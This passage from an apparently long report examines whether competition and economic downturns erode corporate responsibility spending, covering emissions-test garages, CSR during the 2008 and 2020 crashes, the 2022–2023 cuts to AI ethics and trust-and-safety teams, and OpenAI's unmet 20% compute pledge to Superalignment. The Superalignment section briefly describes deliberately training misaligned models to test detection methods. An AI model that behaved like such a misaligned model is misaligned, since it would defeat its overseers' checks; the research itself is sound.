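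The statistical evidence is weaker than the size of the effect suggests. Duanmu and colleagues found no measurable effect of competition until they allowed each city to follow its own trend, and even then the result narrowly missed the usual 5% standard (p = 0.055). Among firms present in all six years, the estimated fall in ratings was about 2 points, enough to take a factory from the best rating to basic compliance. It's hard to believe that tariffs alone had such a large effect. Their measure of competing on cost is also doubtful, because it depends on the gap between a firm's sales and its production costs, which could also be large for a firm with an expensive brand.

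Some of the decline was lawbreaking rather than a fall in CSR, since factories rated 1 or 2 were violating pollution standards. But the effect remained when the study included only ratings above 2, so competition also seems to have reduced the efforts of factories that met the standards.

### Garages that passed more cars

The strongest evidence that competition can worsen conduct comes from vehicle emissions tests in New York State, which Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) studied in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*. The state licenses private garages to run the tests and sets the fee at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Since garages can't compete on price, they compete on service, and most drivers want their cars to pass.

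A garage has a financial reason to pass a customer's car. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the following year. Losing a regular customer also means losing repair work, which can be worth far more than the test fee. Passing a dirty car mainly harms the people who breathe its exhaust.

Bennett and colleagues examined 28 million tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. Each additional garage within 0.2 miles raised the chance of a pass by about 0.07 percentage points. Since only 7% of cars failed, this means one more nearby competitor led to passes for about one in every 100 cars that would otherwise have failed.

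Garages in busy areas might simply test cleaner cars, or learn tricks from their neighbours. Several comparisons point to competition instead:

- Some garages tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars. They had no customers to lose, and did not pass more cars when other garages were nearby.
- Mechanics could cheat by erasing a car's stored fault codes before the test. The rules made this easier for cars from model years before 2001. Competition raised the pass rate for those cars by about 0.25 points and had almost no effect on newer ones.
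- Owners of luxury cars were less likely to switch garages, and competition had no measurable effect on their cars' results.

New garages reacted to nearby competitors about four times as strongly as established ones. The new garages had few regular customers, could not attract more by lowering the fee, and often failed, with 40% stopping tests within a year. A new AI company might also be more willing than an established one to give customers what they want even if it harms the public.

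Leniency in these tests was illegal, so the study concerns compliance rather than CSR. Leniency persisted even though state officials carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover checks on garages in 2010. The difference between older and newer cars suggests that tests that are harder to manipulate may work better. If AI companies can choose who tests their models, outside evaluators may compete by being lenient, as the garages did.

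### What buyers want and can check

One explanation for these conflicting results is that competition improves conduct when the people a company needs to attract want better conduct and can recognize it. The middle two columns of this table are rough judgements.

| Conduct | Do buyers or staff want it? | Can they check it? | Effect of more competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| US manufacturers' programmes for customers and employees | Yes | Mostly | Increase |
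| US manufacturers' programmes for society at large | Some do | Partly | No change |
| Pollution control at Jiangsu factories | Few did | Rarely | Probable decrease |
| Strict emissions tests in New York | Mostly no | Yes | Decrease |

Customers' ability to check what they are buying does not ensure that competition improves its quality. Drivers knew exactly what they were getting from garages, but they wanted leniency, so competition made the tests less accurate. Comparisons within individual studies support the explanation better than the table does, because the table mixes countries and decades. In those comparisons, CSR scores rose more where the public valued CSR, and garages became more lenient only towards customers who might leave.

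The tariff cuts also lowered carbon emission intensity. Demand from buyers doesn't easily explain this, because few buyers know how much carbon a manufacturer emits. The most likely reason is that saving energy also saves money. Some responsible conduct may therefore survive competition even when buyers don't reward it, but only if it reduces costs.

Differences in how researchers measured conduct could also explain part of the disagreement. Flammer and Ding's team both found improvements using ratings, which reflect policies and programmes, while the Jiangsu and New York studies found deterioration using inspections and test results. Competition might lead the same company to start visible programmes and neglect precautions that outsiders can't see, as firms short of cash appear to do. The fall in emission intensity after US tariff cuts is evidence against such a simple split between visible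 and hidden conduct, but Flammer had no data on injuries or pollution to rule it out for the firms in her study.

If buyers' wishes do matter, competition between AI companies should encourage the alignment work that customers want and can test before they buy, such as making a model follow instructions. Customers also want a model without rare, hidden faults, but a short trial won't reveal whether it has any. Some would prefer a model that refuses fewer requests, even when the refusals protect other people, and they can try another company's model if they find one too strict.

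## The market crashes of 2008 and 2020: whether a good reputation paid

Customers and investors can check only part of what a company does and have to take the rest on trust. If trusted companies lose less in a downturn, they have a reason to protect their responsibility spending during one. Shares in US companies with high responsibility ratings fell less in the crash of 2008–2009. Researchers disagree about whether the same happened in 2020, and there is much less evidence that companies kept spending to get this benefit.

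### Goodwill as insurance

Godfrey (2005), in *The Relationship between Corporate Philanthropy and Shareholder Wealth*, argues that goodwill from charitable giving works like insurance and can protect the relationships that make up much of a company's value. These include customers' loyalty to a brand, employees' commitment and regulators' acceptance. Ordinary insurers can't cover them, partly because nobody can measure the loss and partly because companies often cause it deliberately, for example by closing a plant.

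His explanation borrows from criminal law, which usually requires a guilty mind as well as a harmful act. When a company causes harm, people want to know whether it was reckless or unlucky. They can't observe its intentions, so they look at its record and treat a history of generosity as evidence of good character. They may then decide against a boycott or accept a smaller penalty.

Godfrey uses the economics of insurance to work out how much a company should give:

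most it should spend = chance of losing the relationships × their value

If a company's relationships are worth $500 million and it has a 4% chance each year of destroying them through misconduct, it should spend up to $20 million a year on giving to protect them. This assumes that the giving protects them completely, but no contract guarantees that it will.

Under the formula, spending can change in a recession. If falling sales reduce the value of the relationships to $400 million, the company should spend only $16 million. But layoffs and skipped precautions could also raise the chance of a scandal to 5%, which would bring the figure back to $20 million.

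Giving works as insurance only if people know about it, approve of the cause and believe that the company is sincere. If they think the company is trying to buy favour, giving makes its reputation worse. The telephone company AT&T had long supported Planned Parenthood, a reproductive health charity, but stopped in 1990 under pressure from opponents of abortion. Godfrey argues that AT&T lost goodwill on both sides, because the charity's supporters could conclude that it had never been committed to the cause, and opponents had seen it act only when pressed.

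Companies also have to build goodwill before they need it. Godfrey recommends disclosing donations as they happen and keeping them steady. He lists cutting donations to a community among the acts that damage relationships. One of his examples of steady giving is the retailer Target, which gave 5% of its profits, although the amount given under such a policy rises and falls with profits.

A good record of giving helps a company most when other evidence about its character is unclear, and least when it contradicts how the company behaves elsewhere, because the giving then looks hypocritical. Godfrey points out that generosity could not save the energy company Enron or its auditor, Arthur Andersen, after their accounting scandal. An AI company that published alignment research but released models it knew to be dangerous could expect little leniency.

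*The Relationship Between Corporate Social Responsibility and Shareholder Value* (Godfrey, Merrill and Hansen, 2009) tested the theory on 178 legal and regulatory actions against companies between 1993 and 2003. CSR aimed at society at large provided an insurance-like benefit, while CSR aimed at trading partners did not. Helping customers may seem self-interested, so it is weak evidence of a company's character. Flammer found that when US tariff cuts increased competition, companies expanded programmes for customers and employees but not for society at large. Competition may therefore do little to encourage the kind of CSR that best protects a company after a scandal.

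### Share prices in 2008–2009

Most companies outside finance had done nothing to cause the 2008 crash, so they had no misconduct to be forgiven. Lins, Servaes and Tamayo (2016), in *Social Capital, Trust, and Firm Performance*, argue that goodwill helped them anyway because people had become suspicious of companies in general. In surveys by the public relations firm Edelman, the share of Americans who trusted business fell from 58% in early 2008 to 38% a year later. Investors who doubted company accounts in general may have preferred companies with a record of behaving well.

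Lins and colleagues studied 1,673 US companies from August 2008 to March 2009, leaving out financial firms because the government had rescued so many of them. They used net KLD ratings from the end of 2006, before companies could have changed their programmes in response to the crisis. The average share price fell by 39%. Shares in the top quarter of companies by rating did 4.5 percentage points better than those in the bottom quarter, after accounting for differences in industry, debt, cash, profitability and other characteristics. The gap was 7.3 points when they also subtracted the return predicted by each share's usual response to the market.

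About two-thirds of the 7.3-point gap lay between the bottom quarter and the next one up. Avoiding a bad record therefore seems to have mattered more than having an outstanding one. That would limit what a company already doing a reasonable amount could gain by doing much more.

The benefit was substantial but smaller than the benefit of holding plenty of cash. A one-standard-deviation increase in ratings was associated with a return 1.8 percentage points higher, compared with 3.5 points for cash holdings. Lins and colleagues estimated that moving from the bottom quarter of ratings to the top would raise the median company's overheads by about $45 million a year. For a company worth $1 billion, a 4.5-point gain is also about $45 million, so one crash would repay roughly one year of the extra cost. The comparison is crude, since the higher overheads may pay for other things and CSR may have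 other benefits, but it suggests that protection against rare crashes would not justify the spending at every company.

### Whether trust explains the gap

If trust was the reason, ratings should have mattered only when trust was low. Lins and colleagues compared several periods:

| Period | Conditions | Did highly rated companies' shares do better? |
|---|---|---|
| October 2001 – March 2003 | Accounting scandals at Enron and other companies | Mixed evidence |
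| July 2007 – July 2008 | Scarce credit, but steady trust in business | No |
| August 2008 – March 2009 | Scarce credit and falling trust | Yes |
| April 2009 – December 2013 | Recovery | No |

The second row is the most useful. Credit was already scarce after July 2007, but highly rated companies' shares did no better than others' until trust collapsed a year later. This makes it less likely that investors simply expected those companies to cope better with scarce credit. But sales also fell much faster in late 2008 than a year earlier, so the collapse in trust was not the only change.

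Evidence from the accounting scandals is weaker. With only 412 companies, Lins and colleagues found no reliable link between a company's exact rating and its returns, though companies with ratings above zero did 7.3 points better than the rest. *Social capital, trust, and corporate performance* (Lins, Servaes and Tamayo, 2019), their later summary for practitioners, makes this evidence sound firmer than it was by reporting larger gains during the Enron crisis than in 2008–2009.

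Another test used survey data on whether Americans think people can be trusted. Ratings had a stronger effect on share returns at companies with headquarters in more trusting regions. The reasoning is that trusting people believe a company's good works are sincere rather than done for show. The difference between regions narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 5% level, and the survey measured trust in people, not in companies.

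Customers and employees also seem to have treated highly rated companies better. In the two worst quarters, sales fell by an average of 6.9% a quarter, but a company whose rating was one standard deviation higher did about 2.6 percentage points better. It also had higher profit margins and more sales per employee, and it didn't lay off more people than lower-rated companies did. Once Lins and colleagues took these results into account, the link between ratings and ordinary share returns shrank by about half and was no longer statistically significant. So some of the gap in share prices probably came from better business results, and some of the rest from investors' own trust.

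Lenders also seem to have favoured these companies. *The Bond Market Benefits of Corporate Social Capital* (Amiraslani, Lins and colleagues, 2018) studied bond spreads, the extra interest that companies pay because they might not repay their debts. Responsibility ratings had no link with spreads over 2005–2013 as a whole, but during the crisis highly rated companies paid lower spreads and raised more debt. Cheaper borrowing gives a company cash to keep its responsibility programmes going, whereas a higher share price provides cash only if the company sells shares. In the earlier study, the increase in borrowing was small, at about 0.2% of assets for a one-standard-deviation difference in ratings.

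The companies in these studies didn't receive their ratings at random. Lins and colleagues acknowledge that something else about highly rated companies could have helped them in the crisis. Comparing each company with itself can't rule out a hidden strength that matters only in a crash.

### The disputed result from 2020

Early research on the COVID-19 crash found the same pattern. Albuquerque, Koskinen and colleagues (2020), in *Resiliency of Environmental and Social Stocks*, found that US companies with high environmental and social ratings had better share returns and less volatile share prices in the first quarter of 2020. The benefit was greater at companies that spent more on advertising. This supports Godfrey's view that people have to notice good works, though advertising also builds loyalty unrelated to CSR.

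Two later studies found no such protection. In *Does CSR matter in times of crisis?*, Bae, El Ghoul and colleagues (2021) examined 1,750 US companies using ratings from two providers, and neither set of ratings predicted returns during the crash. Demers, Hendrikse and colleagues (2021) also found no benefit in *ESG did not immunize stocks during the COVID-19 crisis, but investments in intangible assets did*. ESG (environmental, social and governance) ratings also cover how a company's board and shareholders control it.

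Differences between companies matter especially in 2020 because lockdowns hurt some businesses far more than others. Suppose the shares of 100 software companies fall by 15% and those of 100 hotel companies fall by 50%. CSR ratings make no difference within either industry, but 80 of the software companies have high ratings and only 20 of the hotel companies do. The highly rated companies lose 22% on average and the others lose 43%. Someone who ignored industry would wrongly attribute the gap of 21 percentage points to CSR.

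Albuquerque and colleagues did control for industry and basic finances, so the disagreement is about subtler differences between companies. Demers and colleagues added each company's investment in intangible assets, such as know-how and software. Companies with more of these assets did better in the crash. Once the analysis included these assets along with industry, risk and financial condition, ratings did not help explain which companies did better.

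Controlling for intangible investment could also remove some of CSR's real effect. Customer loyalty is an intangible asset that responsible conduct may help to build. Researchers also often estimate intangible investment from a company's spending on R&D and overheads, which include much of its CSR spending, so the control may partly measure CSR itself. Even if this objection is right, the 2020 result is still in doubt, because Bae and colleagues also found no benefit. The 2008 result is open to similar doubt, since Lins and colleagues did not control for intangible investment.

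The choice of ratings probably explains only part of the disagreement. A rating summarizes a company's past conduct, while people in March 2020 may have cared more about whether the company gave workers sick pay or kept them employed. Bae and colleagues suggest that ratings may not match what companies do. If so, conduct during the pandemic could have affected share prices even though earlier ratings did not.

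The kind of shock may matter more. The 2008 crisis followed misconduct and recklessness in finance, which made people suspicious of business. The 2020 crash followed a virus and government lockdowns, which gave investors no new reason to think that companies were dishonest. It was also much faster, with the S&P 500 falling by about a third in under five weeks, so customers and employees had little time to show loyalty. On this view, the trust explanation would predict the later findings, just as it predicts no benefit in the credit squeeze of 2007–2008. But there have been too few crashes to test this properly, and anyone could easily excuse a failed prediction by saying that trust had not really fallen.

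The evidence supports a moderate benefit from a good reputation in 2008–2009, but not a general rule that it protects companies in a crash. Goodwill would probably help an AI company more after a scandal that made people distrust the whole industry than after a rise in interest rates that made investors less willing to fund it.

### Brands in the recession

Share prices mostly reflect what investors think. In *Doing Good when Times are Bad*, Bhattacharya, Good and Sardashti (2020) studied consumers' opinions of 137 well-known US companies from 2007 to 2015. They compared the companies' KLD strengths with a survey that measures brand value by how distinctive, respected, familiar and personally relevant people find a brand.

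In ordinary years, companies with more CSR strengths had only slightly more valuable brands the following year, and the link was statistically weak. It was clearly stronger in 2008 and 2009, mainly because people had more respect for the quality of those companies' brands. The proposed reason is that shoppers with less money take more care to avoid a bad purchase. They can't always judge quality in advance, so they use CSR as a sign that a company is well run and treats people properly. A donation may also seem more sincere in a recession because everyone knows money is short. If so, a recession helps meet Godfrey's condition that people believe in the company's motives.

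However, the paper has some troubling inconsistencies. It describes a sample of 454 yearly observations but reports 801 in its main results. Those results show that the recession strengthened the link with perceived quality but not with distinctiveness, while the paper's summary of its hypotheses reports the opposite. The paper also lacks data on how much publicity each company's CSR received, so it can't show whether consumers were responding to programmes they knew about. The sample contains only famous brands, so the results are a poor guide to companies that sell components or software to other businesses.

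### Whether companies kept spending

Even if reputation paid in 2008, companies may not have kept spending to preserve it. Lins and colleagues' main test measured CSR in 2006, so it shows the value of goodwill that companies had already built. Suppose goodwill fades by 10% a year without new spending. A company that stopped all its CSR spending at the start of a crash would save a year's budget and still have 90% of its goodwill a year later, which might appeal to a manager who badly needed cash.

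Godfrey's argument gives a reason not to make the cut, but only if people would notice it. They may then decide that the company was never sincere, and it could lose most of its goodwill at once, as AT&T did.

*Corporate citizenship in times of economic contraction*, from the Boston College Center for Corporate Citizenship, cites a 2018 study by Sakunasingha, Jiraporn and Uyar, which found that companies did not reduce CSR overall in the Great Recession. It takes this as a sign that companies understood CSR's importance for trust. But steady CSR doesn't show why companies maintained it, since they may also keep programmes that save money or are hard to end.

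Bhattacharya and colleagues found that average growth in CSR scores was 0.01 in the recession, compared with 0.15 when the economy was growing. Companies also cut capital spending by 8% and staff by 7%, so they seem to have protected CSR more than investment or jobs. The researchers describe this as companies maintaining their CSR instead of increasing it. Because scores normally rise, it would be equally fair to call CSR mildly procyclical.

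Individual examples are hard to interpret for similar reasons. Disney increased its total contributions from $209 million in 2008 to $227 million in 2009. Microsoft's giving rose from 2.09% of pre-tax profit to 2.61%, so it gave more money only if that profit fell by less than a fifth. Bhattacharya and colleagues report that both brands became slightly more valuable, but two examples aren't enough to show that giving was the reason.

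Ratings seem even steadier in Lins and colleagues' data, where the correlation between companies' scores in 2005 and 2006 was 0.90. But those scores predate the crisis, and the correlation shows only that companies with high scores tended to stay high relative to others, which could be true even if every company had made the same cut. Lins and colleagues also found that companies with high ratings at the end of 2008 had better returns during the crash. This suggests that they had not gained simply by abandoning their programmes, though they could have cut their budgets without lowering their ratings.

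Green and Peloza (2015), cited by the Boston College center, found that advertisements with CSR messages became more common during the recession. This is what one would expect if companies cared about their reputations, but a company can advertise an old programme without spending more on it.

The best evidence that reputation protects CSR in a downturn is still Flammer and Ioannou's comparison of consumer companies with business suppliers. A stronger test would compare spending before and during a crash at companies that had a lot to gain from a good reputation and at similar companies that did not.

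## AI ethics and trust-and-safety teams in the technology layoffs of 2022–2023

The technology layoffs of 2022–2023 come closest to showing how the industry that now funds alignment research treats responsibility spending in a downturn. Large technology companies had AI ethics teams, also called responsible-AI teams, which looked for bias and other harms in their AI systems, and trust-and-safety teams, which wrote and enforced the rules against abuse on their platforms. Twitter, Microsoft, Meta and Twitch closed or broke up AI ethics teams in these two years. But the teams were small, many of their members kept their jobs, and Microsoft ended 2023 with more people working on responsible AI than it had in the spring.

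### From expensive money to the chatbot race

The US Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate from near zero in March 2022 to over 4% by December. Higher rates make borrowing more expensive and reduce what investors will pay for profits expected many years from now, so they sharply lowered technology share prices. In July 2022 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, reported its first fall in revenue since going public. By September its shares had lost more than half their value that year, as Taylor (2022) reported in *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products*.

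Technology companies announced nearly 160,000 job cuts in 2022 and another 101,000 by mid-February 2023, according to Recruiting News Network (2023). They had hired so heavily beforehand that their headcount was still above its pre-2019 level, as Fortune (2023) pointed out. Investors wanted the large companies to spend less, even though most weren't running out of cash. Cheng and colleagues' work on shareholder control is therefore as relevant here as the studies of financial constraints.

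OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and its success added a second pressure. Current and former employees of Google and Facebook told the Washington Post, in an article that Prasashan reproduced, that their companies feared falling behind. Companies that had waited for internal teams to question a new product began to move faster. The two pressures overlap from then on, so the date of each cut helps indicate its cause.

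### How the cuts compare with overall layoffs

If a company cuts 5% of its staff by closing one team in twenty, each closed team loses all its members. If one of those teams works on ethics, the closure will look like an attack on ethics even if managers chose at random. Meta laid off 11,000 people, or 13% of its workforce, in November 2022. VentureBeat reported that the layoffs included an entire 50-person research team, which worked on machine-learning infrastructure rather than ethics.

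| Team | What happened | Company-wide layoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, Responsible Innovation, September 2022 | Closed; most of about two dozen people reassigned | None yet; 13% in November |
| Twitter, machine-learning ethics, November 2022 | All but one of 18 people dismissed | 50% |
| Google, Jigsaw, early 2023 | At least a third of staff cut | About 6% |
| Microsoft, Ethics and Society, March 2023 | Last seven or so people lost their team | Under 5% |
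| Twitch, responsible AI, March 2023 | Closed; a handful of people dismissed | 16% |
| Meta, Responsible AI, November 2023 | Split between product and infrastructure groups | Mass layoffs already over |

Jigsaw, a Google unit that builds tools for content moderation, lost staff at more than five times the company's overall rate. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but a few dozen jobs in one unit are weak evidence about the rest of Google. Interpreting the other closures requires a comparison with everyone at the company who did similar work.

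Microsoft published the figures for a rough one. In Microsoft's *Reflecting on our responsible AI program* (2023), the company counted 129 people working full time on responsible AI that May. If the closure two months earlier cost seven people their jobs, the loss was about 5% of that group:

7 ÷ (129 + 7) = 5.1%

Microsoft dismissed 10,000 of its roughly 220,000 employees in the same round, or 4.5%. On these numbers, it didn't single out responsible AI for job cuts. Software engineers fared worse, making up 14% of technology companies' employees but 20% of those who lost their jobs in 2023, according to data from the research firm Revelio Labs cited in *The layoffs are here for those who chose to 'learn to code'* (Mayer, 2023). But Revelio Labs also found that companies with layoffs had lost a disproportionate number of staff in one responsibility function, diversity.

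### Which safety staff Twitter kept

The best data are on Twitter, because Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, legally required the company to provide them. eSafety's *Basic Online Safety Expectations* (2024) gives staff numbers for the day before Elon Musk bought the company and seven months later. The company supplied the counts, and eSafety found that the company's first answers did not comply with its legal notice.

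| Twitter staff worldwide | 27 October 2022 | 31 May 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust-and-safety engineers | 279 | 55 | −80% |
| Public policy staff | 68 | 15 | −78% |
| Content moderators, employees | 107 | 51 | −52% |
| Content moderators, contractors | 2,613 | 2,305 | −12% |
| All trust-and-safety staff, including contractors | 4,062 | 2,849 | −30% |

According to *Twitter cuts workers addressing hate speech and trust and safety* (Wagner, 2023), about 5,000 of Twitter's 7,500 employees, or two-thirds, had left by January 2023. The 30% fall in the last row is smaller, but it includes contractors, whom the company-wide figure excludes. Moderators employed directly by Twitter lost a smaller share of their jobs than employees overall. Only 55 safety engineers remained, compared with the 93 who would have remained at the company-wide rate, though later departures elsewhere in the company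 may have narrowed that gap.

Twitter's first round of layoffs affected its safety staff less than the rest of the company. Four days before the US midterm elections, Yoel Roth, then its head of safety, announced that 15% of the trust-and-safety organisation had lost their jobs, compared with 50% of the company. Dang (2022) reported in *Twitter exec says 50% employees lost jobs following acquisition* that Roth was trying to reassure users and advertisers, and Engadget's *Twitter’s Head of Safety says election integrity is ‘top priority’* adds that front-line moderators were least affected. The company made deeper cuts later, when there was less public attention.

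Moderators remove the posts that drive advertisers away, so a company soon notices when it has too few moderators. Engineers build the tools that find such posts, and ethics researchers look for faults nobody has complained about yet. Twitter's ethics team, for example, had found and fixed a tendency in its photo-cropping software to favour white faces. Platformer's *How Twitter got research right* observed that Twitter didn't have to do this work and that any executive could easily argue against it. Gizmodo (2022) reported that Twitter also dismissed its whole human rights team. Alignment research on future systems is more like the work Twitter dropped than the moderation it kept.

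Twitter's median time to respond to a report of a hateful tweet rose from 10 hours to 12, and for direct messages it rose from 16 hours to 28. The number of reports users filed per month also rose by about a fifth, according to the company's figures, so the smaller staff may not account for the whole delay.

### Cuts that money explains

Twitter was short of money in a way the other companies were not. Musk had financed the purchase partly with almost $13 billion of debt, which cost about $1.5 billion a year in interest. He said in early November that the company was losing $4 million a day, or nearly $1.5 billion a year. The firms in Flammer and Ioannou's study were under far less financial strain.

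Twitter got a new owner with strong opinions at the same time as it took on the debt, so it is a poor guide to how an ordinary company reacts to expensive credit. Rumman Chowdhury, who led the ethics team, thought that ideology played a part. She told Wired, in remarks quoted by the Berkman Klein Center (2023), that people mistook her team's scientific work for part of a "woke liberal agenda". Musk, like Steve Jobs at Apple, might have cut programmes even without the financial pressure.

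Meta's closure of its Responsible Innovation team also looks like a result of financial pressure, since it came nearly three months before ChatGPT was released. Meta set up the team in 2018 to spot potential harms in new products, and a vice president praised it in a blog post a year before it closed. The savings must have been tiny compared with the $10 billion Meta was investing in its virtual-reality "metaverse". At an assumed $300,000 each, the team's two dozen people cost about $7 million a year, and Meta kept most of them. The downturn probably mattered because it made managers ask what each team contributed, which is hard to show for a team that raises objections.

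Reputation gave these teams less protection than the theory of goodwill as insurance suggests. In Duffy's *‘It’s an especially bad time’*, Katie Harbath, a former public policy director at Facebook, told CNN that years of spending on safety had brought the companies only more criticism, and that chief executives might wonder whether it was worth it. In the same article, Katie Paul of the Tech Transparency Project argued that Twitter's cuts gave other companies cover. If Paul is right, cutting these teams does less damage to a company's reputation when its rivals are cutting too, so it does the least damage in a downturn.

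### Cuts that competition explains

Microsoft's Ethics and Society team had about 30 members in 2020, including engineers, designers and philosophers. They helped product teams turn the company's principles into design decisions. In October 2022 Microsoft cut the team to about seven people and moved most of the others elsewhere in the company. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* cites a recording of the meeting in which John Montgomery, a corporate vice president, told the team that much of it had to move because Microsoft's chief executive and chief technology officer were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers very quickly.

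That meeting is the clearest evidence in these cases that competition can shrink responsibility work by itself, because it took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT and before Microsoft announced its 10,000 job cuts in January. Microsoft had early access to a technology that might let it catch up with Google, and it didn't want to waste that advantage. No rival product had yet forced it to act.

The value of that lead also shows why the team's wages mattered little. Microsoft told investors that every 1% of the search market it took from Google would bring in $2 billion a year, or about $5.5 million a day. Seven people at $300,000 each cost $2.1 million a year. If their advice delayed such a gain by one day, Microsoft would lose more than twice their annual pay. Metal mines faced a similar calculation when ore prices rose.

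The final closure, on 6 March 2023, has a more mixed explanation. *Microsoft's A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal* (Meyer, 2023) points to the fashion for layoffs and the AI race. Microsoft attributed its job cuts to the economic downturn and changing customer priorities, but it kept hiring in "key strategic areas", according to International Business Times' *Microsoft Axes AI Ethics And Society Team As Part Of Mass Layoffs* (2023). It had also invested $11 billion in OpenAI. Microsoft could afford the team's seven salaries, so the closure reflects its priorities more than its finances.

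Financial pressure explains even less of Meta's decision to break up its Responsible AI team in November 2023, because the company's revenue had grown by 23% in the third quarter. Some of the team's members had lost their jobs earlier that year, according to TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team*. Most of the remaining members joined the group building generative AI products, and the rest went to AI infrastructure. Verdict describes the move as part of a plan to put more resources into generative AI.

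Companies responded to competition differently. OpenAI, whose products had started that competition, told the Washington Post in March 2023 that it was still expanding its alignment and trust-and-safety teams, though it later dissolved some teams of its own.

### Whether the work continued in product teams

The companies said they had moved the work, not ended it. GamesIndustry.biz's *Meta disbands Responsible Innovation team* reports a statement in which Meta said it preferred teams for specific issues to one central team. Twitch made every team that worked on AI products accountable for bias, according to Creatori di Futuro's *Big tech companies cut AI ethics staff, raising safety concerns*, a copy of a Financial Times article. Montgomery told the Microsoft team that it was "evolving" and would not go away, but the team closed about five months later.

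There is a reasonable case for spreading the work out. Engineers can fix a problem more easily while they are still designing a product, and a central team may hear about it too late. Chowdhury herself saw possible benefits if companies were serious about it. Companies also dispersed teams that did not work on ethics. Meta had already moved its AI researchers closer to its products in a reorganisation that *Meta Decentralizes AI Effort* compares with similar moves at Microsoft and Google.

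The main objection to placing ethics specialists in product teams is that they work for someone whose job is to launch the product. Former members of Microsoft's Ethics and Society team also said that product staff read the company's principles and could not tell how to apply them. But companies can ignore a central team too. In 2022 the Ethics and Society team warned that Bing Image Creator, a tool that makes pictures from text, could imitate living artists, and proposed blocking their names from prompts. Employees say Microsoft launched the tool in test countries without doing so, while Microsoft says it changed the tool before launch to address the team's concerns.

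It is hard for outsiders to check whether a company has kept a promise to expand its ethics teams. Google said in 2021 that it would double its AI ethics research staff. A year later, a former member of its Ethical AI team told Tech Brew (2022) that this "definitely hasn't happened". The executive in charge replied that the teams were growing but did not confirm that they had doubled.

Microsoft offers the best evidence that work continued. Besides the 129 full-time staff, it counted about 220 people in May 2023 for whom responsible AI was a core part of another job. The total rose from 350 to over 400 in the second half of 2023, according to Nguyen (2024), *Microsoft says it released 30 responsible AI tools in the past year*. Such totals are easy to inflate, because a company could count more part-time contributors while the total hours spent on responsible AI fell. The original 350 people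 would amount to about 173 full-time staff if the part-time group spent a fifth of its time on responsible AI, or about 240 if it spent half.

Microsoft's responsible AI function was still active in 2026. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) counts more than 450 reviews of sensitive uses and nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026. That is about ten product reviews a working day, which suggests that review is now a routine part of releasing a product. Bansal and colleagues found that this kind of responsibility work is the hardest to stop. But routine checks differ from the work of the Ethics and Society team, whose members tried to anticipate harms for which no rules existed.

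Meta's former Responsible AI staff are much harder to trace. In May 2025 the company split its AI organisation again to speed up product development, according to Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* (2025). No executives left and nobody lost a job. But the group that most of the Responsible AI team had joined in 2023 no longer existed in the same form, and there was no longer a separate team whose size would show outsiders how many people at Meta still worked on responsible AI.

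## OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its compute, 2023–2024

OpenAI was expanding its alignment team in early 2023 while Microsoft and Twitch were closing AI ethics teams. That July, it promised a fifth of the compute it had secured so far to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Ten months later it disbanded the team leading that research, and people who knew the team's work said the team had received far less compute than promised. OpenAI's revenue was growing quickly throughout, so falling sales can't explain the shortfall.

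### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced the new team on 5 July. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's cofounder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. They aimed to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, within four years. Existing methods relied on people judging whether a model had behaved well, which they would not be able to do for a system much smarter than themselves.

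The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then run it on vast amounts of compute. To check that the system was trustworthy, the researchers would search its actions and internal workings for signs of bad behaviour. They would also deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether their tests detected the misalignment. This work needed a lot of compute, so a pledge of compute mattered more to the team than a promise to hire.

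OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligent AI. Leike wrote that this was "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023). The announcement also said the team's work would be in addition to existing efforts to make current models such as ChatGPT safer. The pledge was therefore for the kind of alignment research that most resembles CSR, because customers don't pay for it.

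### What the team received

The main account of what happened next is *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), which draws on about six unnamed people who knew the Superalignment team's work. They said the team never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had in July 2023. The team got its compute through the same quarterly reviews as every other team. Between reviews, researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute for new projects. Senior managers routinely refused the team's requests.

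In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one. One of Kahn's sources said that a lack of compute had held back the team's more ambitious ideas. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024. OpenAI then told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs in the company.

Two former employees supported parts of this account under their own names. Leike wrote after resigning that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". William Saunders, who had worked at OpenAI for three years, told a US Senate subcommittee that the team's leaders and many key researchers had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed (Saunders, 2024, *Written Testimony of William Saunders*). Neither man said how much compute the team had received.

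Four people who had worked on or closely with the team estimated that its resources were 1–2% of OpenAI's compute, according to an April 2026 New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. One researcher added that most of this compute was on the oldest group of machines, with the worst chips. The blogger thezvi quotes the passage in *OpenAI #16*.

The four people may include some of Kahn's sources, so the two reports may not be independent. People who left in frustration may also remember the shortage as worse than it was. But the reports agree on the main point, and OpenAI has not published figures that contradict them.

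Even 1–2% of OpenAI's compute would have cost about $70–140 million a year, or roughly $3–5 million for each of the team's 25 members. This range is based on 2024, when Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that OpenAI spent about $6.8 billion on compute: $3 billion to train models, $2 billion for research and $1.8 billion to run models for users. It is only a rough guide to the team's budget, because OpenAI disbanded the team before the middle of that year. Epoch AI also relied on investor documents that included projections, and had to guess how OpenAI spread its research costs over several years.

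### Why outsiders could not check the pledge

OpenAI never said how much compute the team should get each year. One of Kahn's sources said the promise could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each year, or 1–2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

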